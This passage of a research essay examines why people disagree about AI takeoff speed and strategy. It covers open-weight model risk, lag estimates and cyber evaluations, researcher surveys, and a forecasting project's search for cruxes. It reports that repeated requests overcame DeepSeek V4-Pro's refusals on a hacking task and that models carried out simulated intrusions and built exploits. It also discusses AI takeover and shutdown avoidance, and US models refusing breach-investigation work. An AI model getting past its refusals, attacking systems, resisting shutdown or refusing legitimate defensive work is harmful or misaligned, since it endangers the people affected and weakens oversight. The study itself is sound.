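Marginal risk analysis made the missing evidence easier to identify, but no prominent participant seems to have changed sides because of it. NTIA used it to conclude against restrictions (Akin Gump, 2024), and Lofgren cited both Kapoor's paper and the NTIA report as reasons to shelve SB 1047. Bengio and colleagues also accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought this was a reason to prepare. They disagreed with Lofgren about who should have to prove their case before an irreversible release, which measuring marginal risk cannot settle.

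The method can also understate the combined risk of a series of releases. If each new open model adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it, every release looks minor, but ten of them raise the risk by 63%. An analyst can avoid this by measuring each release against the original baseline. The six steps are about misuse, so they leave out Bostrom's worry that openness makes developers race. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later argued for resilience over restriction in their essay "AI as Normal Technology."

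### What a six-month lag is worth

Suppose the best open model always matches the best closed model of six months earlier. In January, a new closed model can find a serious kind of flaw in hospital software. Its developer gives software makers access, and they start fixing the flaws. In July, anyone can download a model that does the same. If the fixes take four months to reach hospitals, the hospitals are protected two months before the open model is released, but if the fixes take nine months, criminals have three months to attack. So even when progress is gradual, the lag helps only if defenders get early access to the closed model and can act on what it finds.

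The same lag in months produces a larger capability gap when progress is faster. If open models trail closed models by six months and some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, closed models lead on that measure by a factor of 2 to the power of 6/*d*.

| Capability doubles every | Closed models' lead after a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
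| 1 month | 64 times |

Now suppose that the closed model can take over AI research in January and that the resulting intelligence explosion lasts four months. Its developer has superintelligence in May. Two months later, in July, the public gets a model that could start the same process. Hospitals' software updates hardly matter by then, because the developer may already be able to decide what everyone else can do.

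If the developer published the weights in January, others with enough computers could start at the same time. Someone who distrusts the developer would want this, but someone who fears careless rivals would want to preserve the lag, which would give the developer up to six months to work on safety before open models caught up. Bostrom's six months of control work would use up the entire lead. As with a single national project, people's positions depend largely on whom they trust to lead.

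The lag between open models and the best closed ones might also grow during an intelligence explosion. A company whose models were doing its research would have reason to keep the newest ones to itself, and outsiders could not learn from models they had never used. The leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they have released. Researchers usually measure the lag from release dates, so the published figures are too low.

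### Open models in late 2026

Most of the strongest open models now come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as "the global default for open-weight AI". Meta has become less open. The research group Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's servers. Alibaba also keeps some of its Qwen models closed.

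Several groups have measured how far open models trail. They include Epoch AI, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Ability and date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, October 2025 | about 3 months | Epoch AI |
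| Overall, May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Overall, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

These estimates show no clear trend, and they depend on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

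The British institute describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders, as in the gradual case in the example above. It also tested the models' own safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal. Running the model through a long simulated attack cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for a model from Anthropic.

In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 try to break into a simulated corporate network, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. On another test, the best US models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never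 did. No one was defending the simulated network, so the result applies best to small, badly protected organizations.

Developers have begun to treat hacking ability as a reason to delay or limit a release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai did something similar in August, giving security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and holding back the weights for two weeks. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model afterwards. Two weeks is little time to fix software that millions of people use. Publishing a fix can also help attackers before it protects users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached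 users into working attacks for about $1,000 per release.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after leading US models refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that found GLM-5.2 refused none of its dangerous tasks, thinks this is overstated. He says that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. They disagree about the fifth step of the marginal-risk method, and the answer probably differs between a software company and a hospital.

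A company can stay close to the leaders through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and suggests that this might also explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking. This is possibly because US models often refuse hacking requests, which gives a distilled model fewer examples to learn from.

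US rules currently apply more easily to closed American models than to open Chinese ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. No one could switch off a model that people had already downloaded. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the White House's voluntary review of new models is due to exempt open ones.

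### Whose assumptions the facts support

The supporters of SB 1047 seem to have judged the timing better than their critics. Within two years of Lofgren's letter, anyone could download a model that could carry out an entire simulated network attack by itself. Axios reports that attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for finding software flaws applied to the models of early 2024 and now needs redoing. None of this shows that open models have brought mass casualties closer, and the hacking results provide little evidence about biological weapons.

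The steady lag fits LeCun's expectation of gradual progress. Closed models have improved enormously since 2024 without widening their lead over open ones. But as with the predictions from the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, evidence from before machines take over AI research is a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

The evidence on whether releasing weights spreads power is harder to interpret. LeCun feared that a few American companies would control AI, and the Chinese releases have given people alternatives, though these depend on a handful of Chinese developers continuing to publish. The releases have also weakened an unstated assumption behind withholding weights, that so few companies can publish a dangerous model that one government could regulate them all. California could have restrained Meta but would have had much less influence over a Chinese company willing to give up business in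 the state.

Bostrom's argument about pausing is also less decisive than it was, because the leading closed companies are now close to each other. In Epoch AI's spring 2026 scores, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of each other, and the best open model was about eight points below the top, though the margins of error were wide. A company that stopped for six months would probably lose its lead to another closed company before an open model caught up. If all the closed companies stopped together, open models would become the main threat to the pause. Open developers that rely on distillation would soon have no new American models to copy, but those making their own discoveries could use the pause to catch up.

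## Surveys of what separates researchers

Most of the people in the debates described so far had defended a position in public for years. Surveys and interviews reach more researchers, so they could show whether those who expect a fast takeoff generally favor different strategies from those who expect a slow one. No survey published by December 2026 seems to have tested whether assumptions about takeoff affect which strategy researchers favor. Some studies asked about only takeoff or only policy, and the few that asked about both did not compare the answers.

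### How many researchers expect an intelligence explosion

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed researchers in October 2023 who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered a $50 reward and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%.

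Each person saw only some of the questions, and about 300 read an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent thought the argument 41–60% likely to be broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. Respondents also estimated how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty.

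Answers to the explosion argument varied widely around the median. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 12% of respondents rated the argument at least 81% likely to be correct, 26% rated it no more than 20% likely, and only 21% chose the middle band.

In 2023, Grace and her co-authors also asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, which set aside the worry that careful projects would fall behind careless ones. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The main results do not show whether people who believed the explosion argument were more likely to want a slower pace.

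Results from a newer wave of the survey are hard to find. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The front page of the AI Impacts blog still did not list them in January 2026.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind experts' different levels of concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also took part in.

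Respondents used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections to AI safety raised in 42 earlier interviews. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

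The first group was also less familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The abstract's figure of 21% for those who had heard of it covers only those who knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always just turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

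Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risk, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The influence could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, since their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh.

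Concern was closely related to when respondents wanted AGI. People who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that they could always turn a bad system off, while people who never wanted it gave 1.8. This links a strategic preference to a belief about control, but none of the nine statements mentions takeoff speed, centralization or open weights. The closest, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", concerns when AGI will arrive.

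The clusters suggest that some disputes over strategy stem from disagreement about whether AI will have goals of its own, rather than about takeoff speed. Someone who thinks it never will has little reason to fear an AI takeover, whether AI improves over weeks or decades. For that person, takeoff speed would matter mainly because of misuse, lost jobs or concentrated power.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Ratings moved slightly toward concern, but the data were too weak to show that the texts had an effect. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

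### What safety researchers say in interviews

Interviews let people explain how their beliefs lead to their recommendations. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a report for the research nonprofit FAR AI, describes conversations with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Euan McLean sought people with a range of opinions and backgrounds, favored those who were senior and easy to reach, and gives no response rate. Nobody was available from MIRI, the organization best known for warning of a sudden takeoff.

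McLean's standard questions covered what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and what safety researchers should do. None were about takeoff speed, which came up in only some of the conversations. McLean used "hard takeoff" to mean a leap to superintelligence within months, days or hours once AI can do most AI research. Four people thought this was likely and one thought it unlikely. Only two people discussed whether one AI system or many would end up in control, and both thought one was more likely. McLean warns that people who didn't mention a view may still hold it, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each view is.

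Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. She supported open-source AI because she didn't want elites to control the technology. She opposed a pause, partly because she thought it would make a hard takeoff more likely once it ended. Alex Turner, another researcher, also opposed a pause, although he would have preferred AI to develop more slowly. He considered the technical arguments for a pause baseless, a reason unrelated to takeoff speed.

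An older set of interviews seems to support the takeoff explanation more strongly. AI Impacts interviewed five people who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Paul Christiano, Ernest Davis, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Rohin Shah. All five seemed to expect takeoff without a discontinuity. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they appeared, which Christiano and Gleave also mentioned as a reason.

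But AI Impacts had chosen its interviewees for their optimism and had no comparison group of pessimists. If 70% of all researchers expected no jump, five picked at random would all expect none about 17% of the time. The interviewers thought the optimists also differed from MIRI researchers on whether companies would fix faulty systems or just work around the faults and release the systems again. Someone who expects gradual progress but careless companies could still be pessimistic, much as John Wentworth was in his reply to Buck Shlegeris.

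### Arguments from a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. A September 2026 revision extended the study to 493 episodes. Two models separately broke each guest's opinions about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third combined the results. The models labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value.

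The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers and searched the roughly 9,200 pairs for premises that contradicted each other. They counted a contradiction as a root disagreement if it did not depend on any other.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
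| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and causes far more often than expected from the number of such premises, and disagreed less about values.

Yann LeCun thought people could manage the risks, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thought permanent control of superintelligence was impossible. One of their root disagreements was about takeoff speed, specifically whether AI would become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four other disagreements depended on it. They also disagreed about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun's argument also included a premise about centralization, that discoveries spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

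Koçak and colleagues do not report how many of the root disagreements across all pairs concerned takeoff. The most common pessimistic argument, appearing 14 times, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Another, that technology was outpacing human oversight, appeared 11 times. On the other side, the argument that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence appeared 10 times, and the argument that AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it appeared six times. Speed is central to only some of these arguments, and the last resembles Field's tool cluster.

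Another result counts against the idea that *unstated* forecasts cause the disputes. Across all the AI topics in the podcast, speakers left 5% of their forecasts unstated, compared with 42.5% of their value premises and about 40% of their definitions. However, the models added an unstated premise only when an argument needed it to make sense, so they could easily have missed a vague picture of takeoff like the one that Shlegeris found had shaped his thinking. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the comparisons between speakers.

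### Asking about takeoff and policy together

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, came closest to the needed survey. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 (14%) in August and September 2025. They found seven of the interviewees through publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through contacts and recommendations. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked at a leading AI company, and nine were academics.

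The interviewers asked participants whether they expected an intelligence explosion, as some thinkers do, and later asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw large obstacles. Participants disagreed about red lines, but almost all favored measures to make AI development more transparent.

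Field and colleagues break down both sets of answers by employer but don't compare the two sets with each other. Their quotations suggest that expectations about takeoff explain some of the opposition to red lines. One company researcher opposed a fixed threshold because AI might cross it without much happening, which is a forecast about takeoff. Another thought verifying that everyone obeyed the rules would be "a nightmare", an objection that applies at almost any takeoff speed.

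Other recent studies leave the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, says the project covers timelines, thresholds and the probability of losing control. These are related to takeoff speed, but someone can expect AGI soon and still expect a slow takeoff. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* collected forecasts of how much AI will speed up AI research.

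### Why a correlation would not be enough

Suppose a new survey did find that people who expect an intelligence explosion are more likely to support red lines. Both views might still depend on where people work. In a made-up example, 70% of company researchers and 30% of academics support red lines, whether or not they expect an explosion. If company researchers are also more likely to expect one, the survey would still find the correlation.

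| Supporters of red lines | Among those who expect an explosion | Among those who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Academics | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

The 24-percentage-point difference in the bottom row comes entirely from the mix of employers. Within each group, expecting an explosion makes no difference.

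Real researchers seem to face this kind of social influence. Participants told Field and colleagues that company leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while an academic who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". They also said that people who already believed in rapid progress tended to leave universities for the companies. *Second Thoughts* suggested that preferences could also shape forecasts.

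Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience gave a median of about 50% for the risk that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, while Grace and her co-authors had found a median of 5% with a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience, and partly to differences in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys are sensitive to who answers and how the question is framed.

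Respondents also need to mean the same thing by "fast". An acceleration spread over three years fits the explosion argument in the AI Impacts survey, but it is too slow for McLean's hard takeoff. In Field and colleagues' definition, AI would "quickly" develop more advanced AI, but no timescale is given, so two people could both answer yes while one imagines a weekend and the other a decade.

A better test would randomly assign each respondent a stated takeoff length. Half would say what governments should do if AI took two weeks to go from human-level ability to superintelligence, and the other half would answer for ten years. Random assignment would roughly balance employers and prior opinions between the halves, so a large difference in the answers would show that takeoff speed affects what people recommend. Researchers would still have to ask each person which takeoff they actually expect,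 because two people could respond to the scenarios in the same way and still disagree today over something else.

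## A forecasting tournament and an adversarial collaboration

Surveys record what people believe but rarely show what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, has run two projects in which people who disagreed about AI risk debated it for weeks or months. In the second, the institute asked participants to look for their cruxes, which makes that project the most direct test so far of whether finding cruxes brings people closer to agreement.

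### The 2022 tournament

The institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other threats were to devastate humanity by 2100. They discussed their forecasts and had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.13% and 0.38%.

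The two groups often agreed about nearer events, so different short-term expectations did not explain the gap. In 2025 the institute scored 38 of the near-term questions and found that the groups were about equally accurate and that both had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Their similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's forecast for 2100. But underestimating progress is a bigger problem for the superforecasters, since many of them thought the risk was low partly because they expected slow progress.

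Some readers thought the tournament had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their views.

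### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 between 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

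Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This narrow definition leaves out a future in which AI takes control but most people survive.

The skeptics prepared by reading the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then suggested possible cruxes. Moderators ran most of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

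Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, but it is hard to attribute this to the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the public's and policymakers' response to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned that the extinction of other human species after modern humans appeared was a less bleak historical comparison than they had thought. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. The project had no control group of similar people who followed the news without taking part, so nobody can tell how much the discussions contributed.

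The disagreement does not seem to have come mainly from misunderstanding. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists mostly matched. Both groups included, for instance, the skeptical arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

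The omission matters because the skeptics' favorite argument was the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. One participant called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". If a catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, multiplying them gives a risk of 0.1%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 77% and the risk is 23%. With these illustrative numbers, the choice of which outcome needs explaining is enough to produce a gap about as large as the one between the groups.

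### How to measure a crux

Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The team selected 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and participants spent about an hour on each of four questions, some of which repeated the quick ones. For each possible crux C, participants estimated the probability that it would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe, U, if it did. The researchers calculated the probability of U if C did not happen.

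They then scored the questions with two measures. Both are based on log scoring, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If the right probability is *p*, someone who says *q* instead loses, on average,

KL(*p*‖*q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the logarithms here are to base 10. The *value of information* (VOI) is how much a person expects to gain, on this scale, from learning whether C happens:

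VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

P(U|C) means the probability of U if C happens. A question has a high value of information if both answers are reasonably likely and would lead the person to very different views. A question about a startling event that almost certainly won't happen has a low value of information.

The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

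D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*‖*b*) + KL(*b*‖*a*)

and

VOD = D now − [P(C) × D if C happens + P(not C) × D if it does not]

The two people usually assign different probabilities to C, so the researchers combine them using the geometric mean of the odds. A positive result means the two should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative result means they should expect to disagree more.

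Here is a made-up example, in which a concerned forecaster and a skeptic consider the same question.

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a "yes" | 40% | 10% |
| Risk after a "yes" | 32% | 0.55% |
| Risk after a "no" | 12% | 0.05% |
| Average risk afterward, using their own chance of a "yes" | 20% | 0.1% |
| Average risk afterward, using the other person's chance | 14% | 0.25% |
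| Value of information | 0.0128 | 0.00027 |
| Share of the highest possible value | 5.9% | 7.9% |

The concerned forecaster expects no change in their own estimate on average, because 0.4 × 32% + 0.6 × 12% = 20%. The same is true of the skeptic and of any consistent forecaster, since someone who expected to be more worried next year would have reason to be more worried now. But the skeptic gives a "yes" only a 10% chance, and so expects the concerned forecaster's estimate to fall to 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 12% = 14%. The concerned forecaster expects the skeptic's estimate to rise to 0.25%. Each expects the other to move toward their own view, so they could bet on it.

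The value of discrimination is the expected drop in disagreement once the answer is known. The two sides put the odds of a "yes" at 2 to 3 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of these odds corresponds to a probability of about 21%. Disagreement is 0.477 now and would be 0.607 after a "yes" or 0.291 after a "no". Weighted by that probability, the average is 0.359, so the value of discrimination is 0.118, about a quarter of the present disagreement. In percentage points, a "yes" would widen the gap from 19.9 to 31.5 and a "no" would narrow it to 12. If the two sides converged, it would probably be because the alarming event didn't happen.

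One skeptic noticed that they had broken the rule about consistent forecasts. They had put the risk at one in 100 million, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. They realized this might mean the forecast was already too low, so they multiplied it by ten. By the end of the project, their forecast was one in a million.

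The same rule limits how much any skeptic can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also reported each question's value as a share of the maximum possible for that person, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

A perfect double crux in CFAR's sense would score close to the maximum. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% otherwise. They differ only over the probability of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Learning whether the growth happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. If a hidden assumption about takeoff speed were behind most disputes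 over AI risk, a question about fast progress should have produced a similar result.

### The cruxes they found

None of the questions came close. The best one was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic gave it 1%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, the answer to some version of this question would bring their views closer together than the answer to any other question that resolves by 2030.

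The pair with the median result had the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20% and would hardly change that whatever METR found. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would rise to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.4% if it did not. Their combined probability that METR would find them was about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement, and describe this as about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the two forecasts. The 5.35% is on the logarithmic scale, and a plain average of the same forecasts gives about 1.0 point. As in the made-up example, the two would probably converge because METR had not found the abilities and Yael had become less worried.

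Pairs varied widely around the median. For another pair, the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement. Some concerned participants would even be reassured if METR found dangerous abilities, because it would show that the tests worked and might prompt governments to act. Others thought such a finding would mean less time to prepare, and that this would outweigh the benefit.

Many subjects of debate about AI turned out to be weak cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, whether AI would write top-ten apps and published review articles by itself, and whether the US government would require testing before AI systems are deployed. Many participants thought 4% growth would not be very surprising and saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe. Other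 questions may have been poorly worded. A question about published examples of AI systems pursuing instrumental goals had no value because some participants thought such examples would be too easy to produce or too hard to judge, although both groups considered the underlying idea important.

One of the capability milestones already seems to have been reached. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics put it at 20% and the concerned group at 10%. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. By the participants' own forecasts, this should hardly affect their disagreement, because after a "yes" the median skeptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned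 participant at 20%. They might react more strongly to the actual result, since the speed of the solution is more informative than a bare "yes".

People were not very reliable at forecasting their own reactions. The concerned participants mostly did not expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying attention. Participants also considered a scenario in which AI causes two disasters, the second much larger than the first. The median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but when they spent an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than if the disasters never happened.

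### Questions about fast progress

The question closest to a software-only intelligence explosion was whether, by 2030, the computing power needed to match the best result on a major AI benchmark would fall a hundredfold within a single month. Both groups regarded this as a sign that AI was improving itself, and nearly everyone agreed it would be bad news. The concerned group gave it a 15% chance and the skeptics 2%. The question was one of the better convergent cruxes, but it would remove only 1.4% of the disagreement for the median pair.

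The two groups disagreed much more about economic growth. Participants estimated the chance that, in some year by 2070, world output would be more than 15% above its previous record. Output growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, slightly slower than the four-year doubling in Paul Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. The median estimate was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. The lowest estimate in the concerned group was 15%, above the skeptics' highest of 11.2%.

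This was the most informative question for the concerned group, worth about 9% of the maximum for its median member. But it was a *divergent* crux, meaning that the median pair should expect the answer to increase their disagreement, by about 5%. Ten of the 22 participants said explosive growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower the risk and four said it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, six said lower and five said higher. Some participants reasoned that an economy growing so quickly would contain extremely powerful AI, which is dangerous. Others reasoned that if people had put such AI to work and survived, they must have learned to control it.

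This is a problem for the view that takeoff speed explains the disagreement. Persuading a skeptic that explosive growth is coming would remove a large difference in forecasts, but the skeptic might conclude that AI was under control, and the two sides would still have to argue about whether powerful AI can be safe. The question may also have been a poor measure of takeoff. As critics of Christiano's definition pointed out, AI could become far more capable than people before economic statistics showed much change.

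### 2045 and 2450

Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, a prospect that many public debates focus on. The project defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

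These dates imply that a typical skeptic expects more than three centuries to pass between AI that can do nearly all cognitive work and AI that dominates the world, far longer than the years or decades people usually mean by a slow takeoff. They don't give the length of a takeoff directly, because powerful AI could arrive at any time before 2100. The concerned group expected AI to dominate within about 22 years of the project, which leaves little time for a long transition.

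The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting the later stages to be slow. Even if AI could do 95% of tasks, the rest might be important and hard to automate, as had happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to take control of resources. AI might run out of suitable training data. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave this outcome about a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. The concerned group replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that an AI without robots could act through computers or by paying or blackmailing people.

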